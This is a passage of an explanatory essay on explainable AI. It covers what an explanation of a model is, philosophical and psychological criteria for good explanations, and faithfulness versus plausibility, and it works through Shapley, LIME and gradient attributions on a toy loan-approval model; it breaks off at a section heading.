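# What Counts as an Understandable Explanation of an AI Model

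## What is being explained when an AI model is explained?

An explanation of an AI model answers a question about why or how the model produced an output. Organisations use AI models to score loan applications, screen job candidates, read medical scans and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The people affected often want a reason for the result, as do developers looking for faults in the model and regulators overseeing its use. Research on how to give such reasons is called explainable AI, or XAI. Parts of it are older than the name. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) dates its start as a formal field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme to fund it. A neighbouring field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the algorithms that neural networks have learned.

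Philosophers divide an explanation into the thing explained, the thing that explains it, and a link between them, which most accounts treat as causal. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) applies this scheme to AI. Much of the confusion about explaining AI begins with the thing explained, because "explain the model" can mean several different questions, and an answer that is true for one can be false for another.

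### A model and its parts

A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Developers usually produce the function with a learning algorithm instead of writing it by hand. They give the algorithm many examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, and it adjusts the numbers inside the function until the function's outputs come close to the right ones. The separate items in an input are its features. According to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the features in the credit models of the American company FICO include a person's debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts. A decision rule may turn the model's output into an action, as when a spam filter discards every message whose score passes a threshold.

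Many current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from earlier layers, using weights that stay fixed after training, and passes on the result. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and the numbers they compute, which change with the input, are called activations. Researchers also use "feature" to mean a pattern they find among the activations. The term "internal feature" distinguishes such a pattern from a feature of the input.

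A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Everything the network computes between the text and the probabilities consists of activations, which are long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call activations opaque to a human reader.

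A neural network can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Anyone with a copy can read every weight, compute the output for any input, and repeat or alter any step exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move single atoms at will. Such a physicist would still have work to do before understanding the weather. Likewise, a complete and accurate printout of the weights would answer almost no one's questions about the network.

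### The loan model

A made-up model, small enough to see through, makes it easier to compare kinds of explanation. An applicant for a loan has three yes/no features: a steady job (J), ownership of a home (H) and an affluent postcode (P), each written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model approves the loan if the applicant has a steady job or owns a home, or both. It ignores the postcode. Inside it, one hidden unit computes

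h = J + H

and the output is "approve" when h is at least 1, and "refuse" otherwise. The value of h is the model's only activation.

Half of the applicants have a steady job (J), half own a home (H), and the two are independent, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. Every homeowner lives in an affluent postcode (P) and nobody else does, so P always equals H. This perfect match exaggerates a common situation, in which two features go together and the model uses just one of them.

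The applicant whose case needs explaining has all three features, and the model approves the loan.

### Three questions

Someone who asks for an explanation of a model may want to know why it gave a particular output, how it works in general, or why the world is as the model predicts. For the loan model, the answer to "why this approval?" refers to one applicant, who has a steady job and a home. The answer to "how does it work?" is the rule, which covers every applicant, including those the model refuses. The loan model cannot explain why people with steady jobs or homes should be good borrowers, because its definition does not include repayment. Both answers about the model would still be true if every borrower it approved defaulted.

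Mistaking an explanation of a model for an explanation of the world can do harm. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. A researcher could truthfully explain one patient's low score by saying that the patient had asthma, and explain the model in general by saying that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Neither explanation means that asthma protects anyone from pneumonia. Presumably doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withhold the treatment that had kept those patients alive.

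Afroogh and colleagues argue that XAI methods, by default, explain the model and not the world. One of their examples is a model that predicts loan defaults. An explanation tool may mark age as important even though age has no direct relationship with default, because the model uses age to correct other features that do predict it. For instance, savings might be informative only after adjusting for how long the person has had to save. The model does rely on age, but a reader can't conclude from this that older or younger people default more often.

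They separate this mistake from the older one of taking a correlation for a cause. An explainer may find a pattern inside a model and wrongly report that it drove the output. Or the explainer may correctly identify what drove the output but let the reader take it for a cause in the world. A single explanation can make both mistakes.

Scientists often care about a model only as a way of learning about the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this aim from auditing the model, and criticizes current research for often conflating the two. In its example, a researcher named Laura predicts the mathematics grades of pupils in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. She starts with a straight-line formula in which each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 points to the predicted mathematics grade. This number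 is part of the model, but if the formula's assumptions hold, it also estimates how strongly the two grades are related among the pupils.

Laura then tries a three-layer neural network with all the available features. The mean squared error, a measure of how far the predictions miss, falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but the individual weights no longer correspond to anything at the school. A single weight may raise a prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others. Laura can still study how the whole network's predictions vary with the Portuguese grade, but without further assumptions she learns only about associations among the pupils' characteristics, not causes.

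Afroogh and colleagues doubt that XAI can in practice study models alone, without considering the world outside them. Doctors and other professionals are among the intended readers of these explanations, and words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" can lead them to infer causes outside the model. The objection is fair, though it applies more to how people present explanations than to the study of models itself.

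Someone who asks for an explanation may really be asking whether the decision was right. Freiesleben and König call the good reasons for a decision its justification and the actual reasons its explanation. Suppose the bank defends the approval by pointing to the applicant's affluent postcode. Some lenders might accept that as a good reason, but it isn't part of the explanation, because the model would have approved the same applicant at any address.

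### One output or the whole model

In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt calls explanations of one or a few outputs local and explanations of the whole model global. A local explanation need not retrace every step; naming one critical feature value can be enough. A full global explanation requires that one person can follow the model's logic to all its possible outputs, which Mittelstadt considers practical only for fairly simple models. A model's size can matter more than its type. Lipton points out that a linear formula with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

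The loan model approves anyone who has a steady job or a home. Even with a rule this simple, explaining one decision and explaining the whole model give different information. Suppose the model approves an applicant who has both a job and a home. A stricter model that required both would also approve this applicant, so the approval alone can't show which rule the model follows. Knowing the rule doesn't settle how much of the credit for this approval should go to the job and how much to the home, because either would have been enough.

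With language models the gap is far wider. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The researchers graphed the internal features behind that output and found three main paths, which started from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and promoted their first letters. The graph explains one output for one prompt. To find mechanisms that hold across many prompts, the researchers examined global weights, the connections between internal features that stay the same for any text. Interference among the connections often made these harder to read than the graphs, but the team did use them to work out how the model adds small numbers.

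A global explanation has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the thing being explained is therefore how a network generalises, meaning how it handles data that was not in its training set. For years the leading teams hoped to explain whole networks in this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term agenda of fully understanding networks to work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

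Some researchers are still ambitious about how much they can explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that networks are far easier to understand than the field had feared. He writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. That would be substantial progress, but describing each neuron would still not explain how they produce an answer together.

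### Four kinds of answer

Even a question about one output can have different kinds of answer. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines a competent job candidate, Nora, whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Nora might learn which of her features correlate with rejection. She might learn that a feature, such as her ethnicity, caused her lower score. Or someone might compare her with Aron, who got the post with a very similar CV but had stayed longer in his job. Kasirzadeh also includes answers about the algorithm's design, such as the choice of training data or of the mathematical objective used in training. Nora does not want a just-so story that merely arranges events so that they make sense.

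Kasirzadeh counts scores of feature importance among the correlational answers. Many methods, however, compute such scores by changing a model's inputs and recording what happens to the output, which nobody needs to do to find a correlation, so the scores deserve a heading of their own. Stories deserve one too, because people so often receive them. Here is one sentence of each kind about the loan applicant:

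| Kind of answer | A sentence about the approval |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Measured against an applicant with none of the three features, the steady job and the home share the credit for the approval equally, and the postcode gets none. |
| Correlation | The model approves applicants from affluent postcodes, such as this one, more often than applicants from other postcodes. |
| Causal claim | If this applicant had neither a steady job nor a home, the model would refuse the loan, whatever the postcode. |
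| Narrative | After years of steady work the applicant bought a home in an affluent area, and the model recognised a reliable borrower and approved the loan. |

These are four different claims. The attribution divides credit among the inputs, and the division depends on the imagined applicant used for comparison. The correlation is a fact about the population. It holds even though the model ignores the postcode, and anyone with a list of past applications and results could find it without using the model. The causal claim concerns a case that did not occur, so supporting it requires either knowing the rule or changing the inputs and running the model again. It does not determine how to divide the credit between the job and the home.

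The narrative is the easiest of the four to remember because it puts events in order and leads to an ending. It is also the only one with parts that correspond to nothing in the model. The years of work are not among the features, the area made no difference, and the unit that adds J to H does not recognise anybody. But a narrative can be accurate. Every step in this one is true: "The applicant had a job and a home, the model added the two together, the sum reached the threshold, and the loan went through."

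## Which criteria have philosophers and psychologists proposed?

A statement can be true without explaining a model's decision. For example, a loan applicant may live in an affluent postcode, but that doesn't explain why the model approved the loan if the postcode played no part in the decision. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation needs besides truth, and psychologists have studied which explanations people accept from one another.

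### Five accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim opened the modern debate in 1948. In their view, explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) illustrates this with a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. Its movement follows from the law that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close to it.

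Hempel later added statistical explanation for events that no strict law covers. The premises of a statistical explanation make the event more probable but do not guarantee it. For example, a patient's BRCA1 mutation and the higher rate of breast cancer among people with that mutation together explain her cancer statistically.

Both accounts count some arguments as explanations when they explain nothing. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that a hexed sample of salt will dissolve, although the hex has no effect. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a statistical example in which a reported shark attack lets us predict with 85% confidence that ice cream sales will be above average that day. The attack doesn't explain the sales, and hot weather may well cause both.

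Wesley Salmon argued that we explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. Causal processes, such as a sound wave travelling through air, carry their structure from place to place. In causal interactions, these processes meet and change each other. Noise cancellation works because a sound wave interferes with its inverse.

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver require an explanation to describe a mechanism, a set of entities and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, with no gaps between start and finish. In protein synthesis, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the process runs from the RNA binding to a ribosome to the release of the finished protein. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a heated metal rod to distinguish a mechanism from a law. One can explain the rod's expansion by the law that all metals expand when heated, or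 by the mechanism, in which its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit farther apart on average.

Any description of a mechanism has to stop at some level of detail. One explanation may treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single level is the real one, and that the choice of level depends on what the researcher wants to do. The paper applies this to neural networks, where many researchers still hope to find the one true set of parts.

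James Woodward holds that one thing helps to explain another if intervening on the first would change the second. A person who understands an event can therefore say what would have happened if things had been different. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but couldn't say what would happen if all human activity ceased or a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why. Woodward's account also rules out the hex as an explanation, because the salt would dissolve without it.

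Each account yields a different explanation of the loan approval:

| Account | Explanation of the approval |
|---|---|
| Law | The model approves whenever h is at least 1. For this applicant h is 2, so it approves. |
| Statistics | The model approves three quarters of all applicants but every applicant with a steady job, and this applicant has one. |
| Causal processes | The values for the job and the home pass to the hidden unit and combine there, and the sum passes on to the output. |
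| Mechanism | A unit adds the two values, and a threshold turns any sum of at least 1 into "approve". |
| Intervention | With neither a job nor a home, the same applicant would get a refusal. A different postcode would change nothing. |

### Can a network be too complex to explain?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. They are replying to the many developers who believe that more accurate networks are harder to explain, because accuracy on difficult problems takes complexity. In the steel bearing example, adding the distance of the magnet, the friction of the table and the detailed laws of magnetism and motion makes the deduction longer, but the conclusion still follows from laws and facts. Similarly, an inference remains statistical when new statistical evidence raises or lowers the probability of an event, and a mechanism with more parts is still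 a mechanism.

Erasmus and colleagues test the claim on an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in a hospital it matched the experts' assessments 90% of the time. We can explain one of its classifications by deducing it from the numbers that make up the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable category. Hardly anyone could take in such an explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues insist that understanding is separate from explanation. Understanding requires something in the person as well as an explanation, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not.

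The argument succeeds partly because it requires little of an explanation, and Erasmus and colleagues admit that many bad explanations qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi examine the same kind of step-by-step record, which they call the straightforward explanation. They agree that it is valid but judge it poor because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately. Complexity therefore makes a usable explanation harder to find, but it doesn't prevent an explanation from existing.

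Erasmus and colleagues call the search for a usable one interpretation. To interpret is to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and they distinguish several ways of doing it:

- A local interpretation covers fewer cases. A network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number returns positive numbers unchanged, so for those the explanation can be simpler. For homeowners, the loan model's rule shrinks to "approve".
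- An approximate interpretation replaces the network's function f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close to it, for instance by keeping the average of (f − g)² small.
- An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure of the original explanation and puts it in more familiar terms.

An interpretation can also leave the result alone and simplify only the route to it, as when a mathematician finds a shorter proof.

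### Páez and Krishnan

Páez proposes aiming for understanding instead of explanation. An explanation has to be true, and Páez holds that nobody can find true explanations of an opaque network's decisions. Even someone who examined the training data and all the weights could not trace a success or failure to particular causal paths in the hidden layers. Understanding does not require complete accuracy. A subway map, for example, distorts distances and misplaces tunnels to make the system easier to grasp, though it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez wants simplified models to represent opaque ones in the same way.

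Páez's claim of impossibility is the weaker part of his argument. He points to the randomness in training, but a trained network computes the same activations whenever it gets the same input. Ameisen and colleagues have since traced the paths by which a language model completed an acronym.

The other half depends on which falsehoods are harmless. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a man who thinks vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly speaking false, but the engineer does understand the collapse. Both examples are convincing because the errors differ. Newtonian physics is wrong by far too little to matter for a bridge, while blaming vandals gets the cause of the fire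 wrong. An explanation of an AI model can likewise use approximate numbers, as long as it doesn't give the wrong cause.

Much of the disagreement between Páez and Erasmus and colleagues is about terminology. Páez calls a simple model that stands in for a network an alternative to explanation, while Erasmus and colleagues call it an interpretation by approximation. But they also disagree about whether people can understand something they can't explain. Páez thinks they can, because an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can show someone why planets sometimes seem to move backwards even if that person couldn't put the reason into words.

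Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the field needs a definition of interpretability. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Krishnan would discuss those ends directly, since there may be other ways to reach them. For example, a bank could check for discrimination by comparing its approval rates for different groups, without explaining individual decisions.

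Krishnan also warns that a causal account may not supply the reasons people want. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes a comparison to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. This is a sound objection to the idea that one explanation suits everyone. It has less force for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, because the explanation is itself the applicant's goal. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept.

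### What people expect of an explanation

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and criticised AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, even when they mention only the first.

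A contrast can make the explainer's work easier. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, note that the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause. Suppose the loan model refuses a woman who has none of the three features but approves her sister, who has no steady job either, and the woman asks why. "Your sister owns a home" is a complete answer, even though it leaves out the part of the rule about jobs. But the sisters also live in different postcodes, so the explainer must know which of the two differences the model uses.

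Explanations are also selected. People rarely expect an explanation to give every cause of an event. They pick one or two from a list that may be endless, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Explanations are social in that the explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and fits it to what the listener seems to believe already.

Miller's remaining finding is that people find causal explanations more satisfying than purely statistical ones, even though probabilities matter to whether an explanation is true. For example, someone told "The model approves most people like you" will still wonder why, unless the explanation also gives a cause for the pattern.

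These findings come mainly from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller reasonably argues that they are a good starting point for AI, but they don't prove that people want the same from software. They also describe which explanations people accept, which can include bad ones.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Understanding is hard to study if it is a private state of mind. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing it by what a person can do. They name six groups of abilities and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants.

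A hiring manager who *recognises* what an output means can tell that the system has ranked April tenth. *Assessing* the output means judging whether something is wrong, for instance whether a protected characteristic influenced the ranking. A careers consultant who can *predict* the rankings can tell April where to apply. April *intervenes* by adding information that she knows will improve her rank, and a developer intervenes by changing the system itself. *Explaining* means stating the causes of an output or how the components work together. *Designing* means specifying a whole system that meets given requirements.

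The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but the order isn't strict. Someone who knows nothing about hiring might be able to explain an output but not assess whether it is appropriate. Not everyone needs all six abilities. April can settle whether the system treated her unfairly by assessing one decision. An auditor who has to vouch for the whole system must also predict that its future outputs will meet the same standard. The approach partly does what Krishnan asked for by tying understanding to a purpose. Researchers can also turn each ability into a test.

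A person can have some of these abilities and still be wrong about the model. For example, someone might believe that the loan model approves anyone with a steady job or an affluent postcode, when it actually uses home ownership rather than postcode. Because the two always match among the applicants, this person will predict every decision correctly. The error shows only when they try to intervene, say by advising a refused applicant to rent a flat in an affluent area, which would not change the decision.

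### The explanatory virtues

Researchers who study a network's internal workings can reach rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two teams that analysed the same task and reached seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they described contradict each other. To help researchers choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect explanatory virtues, which are properties they take to be signs of truth. They draw on the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper, the physicist David Deutsch, Hempel, and Bayesian probability theory.

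| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the existing data probable. |
| Descriptiveness | It fits each observation taken singly. |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several observations together better than it does one by one. |
| Precision | Its predictions rule out many possible outcomes. |
| Power | Its predictions are precise about single observations. |
| Unification | Its predictions connect separate observations. |
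| Prior probability | Background knowledge makes it likely before the data come in. |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions. |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates it. |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that its inventor didn't have. |
| Falsifiability | It makes testable predictions that could fail. |
| Being hard to vary | No small change would give a better balance of accuracy and complexity. |
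| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles. |

Most of these have mathematical definitions. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, co-explanation is

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)].

For instance, suppose two lamps are each on half the time, and E is the explanation that one switch controls both. Given E, the probability that both are on is 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the co-explanation is −1 − (−2) = 1 bit.

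Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be falsifiable and to give a continuous causal chain. Among valid explanations, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They illustrate the last with Deutsch's example of the seasons. A Greek myth attributes winter to the grief of the goddess Demeter while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but it is easy to vary because a different goddess with a different grief would explain winter just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the earth's axis has no details that could be replaced so easily, and it correctly implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons.

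No single virtue is a reliable sign of truth. Conspiracy theories often do very well on descriptiveness and co-explanation, because they account for odd details and connect everything to a hidden cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that such theories are not simple, but acknowledge that interpretability researchers have not yet settled on a measure of simplicity. A short description can also be hard to understand. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. The virtues help researchers choose between theories, but are of little use for judging what a loan applicant could follow.

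### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process behind a model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

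Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works. Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

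Comparing outputs isn't enough to establish faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model from one whose steps also match the model's internal steps. For example, an explanation might say that the loan model counts what an applicant lacks and refuses if both the job and the home are missing. This always gives the right output but the wrong value for the hidden unit. Their test compares an explanation with the model's activations over a chosen set of data, so the result can depend on which data are chosen. Among the bank's applicants, the mistaken postcode rule passes this test because J + P always equals J + H. To expose the mistake, someone has to try an input with an affluent postcode and no home.

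Jacovi and Goldberg regard perfect faithfulness as a "unicorn". An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so it will differ from the model somewhere. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

Two years later, Jacovi and Goldberg moved the emphasis to the listener in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022). They call an explanation successful if it gives the listener a coherent mental model, one that further observations of the AI do not contradict. They argue that faithfulness helps with this but isn't necessary, since people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee of correctness and revise them when something doesn't fit.

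The postcode rule shows why coherence can't replace faithfulness. A listener who believed it would have a coherent mental model but a false belief, and could watch the bank's decisions for years without seeing a contradiction. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting listeners explore contrasting cases, but this would expose the mistake only if someone thought to try the right case.

### Where the criteria conflict

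Short explanations and complete ones serve different needs. People want one or two causes, while a complete record of the mammogram network includes every weight. Páez wants simplified models to be faithful and comprehensible, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be accurate and simple. In both cases, improving one quality often weakens the other, so a researcher can only look for the best available balance. An explanation can leave things out and still be true. "Your sister owns a home" is short and true, and it would mislead the woman only if she took it for the whole rule. Páez therefore requires that the limits of simplified models be disclosed.

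An explanation should not trade truth for plausibility. A false explanation is worse when it is convincing, because people act on it. Plausibility is valuable only when the explanation is already faithful to the model, and it is not evidence of that faithfulness.

A faithful explanation can also lead people to mistake a fact about the model for one about the world, as with the asthma patients. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not justify that inference. Scientists who explain a model to learn about nature have at most a hypothesis, which they need to check against independent theory or experiments.

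Six requirements take account of these conflicts, and apply to a score or a correlation as well as to a story:

1. The explanation is faithful. What it says about the model's computation is true at the level of detail it offers, and any simplification leaves the answer to the question intact.
2. It answers the question asked, including the contrast the person has in mind.
3. It claims no more than its evidence supports. Evidence about one output doesn't establish a general rule, and evidence about a model doesn't establish a fact about the world.
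4. It is short enough to hold in mind, for the person who has to use it.
5. It hangs together. Its parts don't contradict each other, and the reader can see how each bears on the output.
6. It lets the reader predict what the model will do with new or changed inputs, a quality known as simulatability.

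## What does a feature attribution tell the reader?

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that her income added 0.2 to her rating and her late payments took off 0.5. Such a list is short and looks precise, and software can produce one for almost any model. But the scores depend on the baseline, which is the applicant or average used for comparison, so a single decision can have several correct sets of scores.

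### Shapley values

Many attribution methods come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as the players and the output as the winnings.

The calculation starts with every feature hidden and reveals them one at a time. Each time, the expected output may change, and the feature just revealed gets credit for the change. Because the change can depend on what is already visible, the method goes through every possible order and takes the average:

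φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are visible. The last bracket is the change in that expected output when i is also revealed. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

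Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Players who always contribute the same amount get the same share.
- A player who never contributes gets nothing.
- When two games are combined, a player's share is the sum of the shares from each.

Software for explaining models often relies on this proof. The best-known example is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. But the proof takes v as given, and most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compared several methods based on Shapley's formula and found that they gave very different scores for the same input because they filled in the missing features differently.

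An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Software therefore usually samples some of the orders or sets, though a fast exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

### Four sets of scores for one approval

We can work out the scores by hand for the loan model, which approves anyone with a steady job or a home. The applicant has all three features. We write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

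Suppose the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features. The output is 0 when all three features are hidden. Revealing either the job or the home changes it to 1, where it stays. The job comes before the home in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. Revealing the postcode never changes the output, so it scores 0.

Now suppose the baseline is someone who owns a home in an affluent postcode but has no job. The model approves that person too. The output is 1 throughout, so all three scores are 0.

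The baseline can also be the whole population. The model approves three quarters of all applicants, so the expected output starts at 3/4. If the method draws the hidden features independently of the visible ones, revealing the job or the home raises the expected output to 1. Whichever is revealed first gets the extra 1/4, so each scores 1/8 on average. Revealing the postcode still adds nothing, because the method keeps drawing the home from the whole population.

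Merrick and Taly proved that such scores are averages of the scores from comparisons with single applicants. A quarter of the applicants have neither a job nor a home, and compared with them the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Compared with everyone else the scores are all 0, because the model approves those people as well. The averages are therefore 1/8, 1/8 and 0.

Finally, the method can draw the hidden features only from applicants who share the visible ones. Everyone in an affluent postcode owns a home, so revealing the postcode now raises the expected output to 1. Whichever of the three features is revealed first gets the whole 1/4, so each scores 1/12 when averaged over all orders.

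| Comparison | Job | Home | Postcode | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the features | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Why did the model approve this applicant and not someone with none of the three? |
| An applicant with a home and an affluent postcode but no job | 0 | 0 | 0 | Why did the two applicants get different results? (They didn't.) |
| The population, with hidden features drawn independently | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | Which features that the model uses lift this output above the average? |
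| The population, with hidden features drawn to match the visible ones | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | How much does learning each feature raise our expectation of an approval? |

All four calculations are correct. The row of zeros means that the model approves both people being compared, so there is no difference to explain. This row is the easiest to misread, because it seems to show that the model ignores everything about the applicant. A reader who sees the scores without the comparison can't tell what the scores explain.

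### Should an ignored feature get credit?

Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose model recommends every man who applies and no women, regardless of how well they can lift. Nine tenths of the applicants are men, including all the good lifters. For a man who lifts well, conditional sampling, which draws hidden features to match the visible ones, gives his sex and his lifting ability attribution scores of 0.05 each. Independent sampling gives his sex 0.10 and his lifting ability 0. The conditional scores would therefore make a rule based only on sex look half based on strength.

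There is still a case for conditional sampling. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions redlining, in which lenders refuse people from certain neighbourhoods. An auditor looking for such practices may want to credit any feature that can stand in for another.

Conditional scores also depend on which features someone chose to list. If we leave the postcode out of the loan explanation, the job and the home score 1/8 each. If we include it, the job drops to 1/12 and the home and postcode together score 1/6, so the job seems less important even though the model is the same.

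Independent sampling has a different fault, which is that it creates inputs that never occur, such as a homeowner outside the affluent postcodes. The network's training data contained nothing like them, so its outputs for them may be little more than guesses, and those outputs affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because both kinds of sampling have faults.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use independent or conditional sampling. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and describes both positions. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent sampling for almost all uses because conditional sampling conflates association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional sampling for risk management because they distrust scores that depend on unrealistic inputs. For someone who asks why the model approved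 a loan, independent sampling is the better choice because it gives no credit to features the model does not use.

### LIME and gradients

LIME, another widely used method, approximates the model near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The numbers in the formula are the scores. If all eight combinations of the loan features count equally, the best-fitting formula is

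1/4 + J/2 + H/2.

The scores are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But for this applicant the formula gives 1.25 and the model gives 1, so the scores describe an approximation of the model.

Gradient methods measure how steeply the output rises when a feature increases very slightly. Gradients take little computation for a neural network, even when the input is an image and every pixel gets a score. Researchers display these scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest scores.

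A gradient can miss a feature that matters. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but at x = 1 the slope is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients solves this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line.

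In the example it recovers the full 0.993, but the result depends on a baseline. For images, a common choice is a completely black picture. Every black pixel in the input then scores 0, because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

### Saliency maps of random networks

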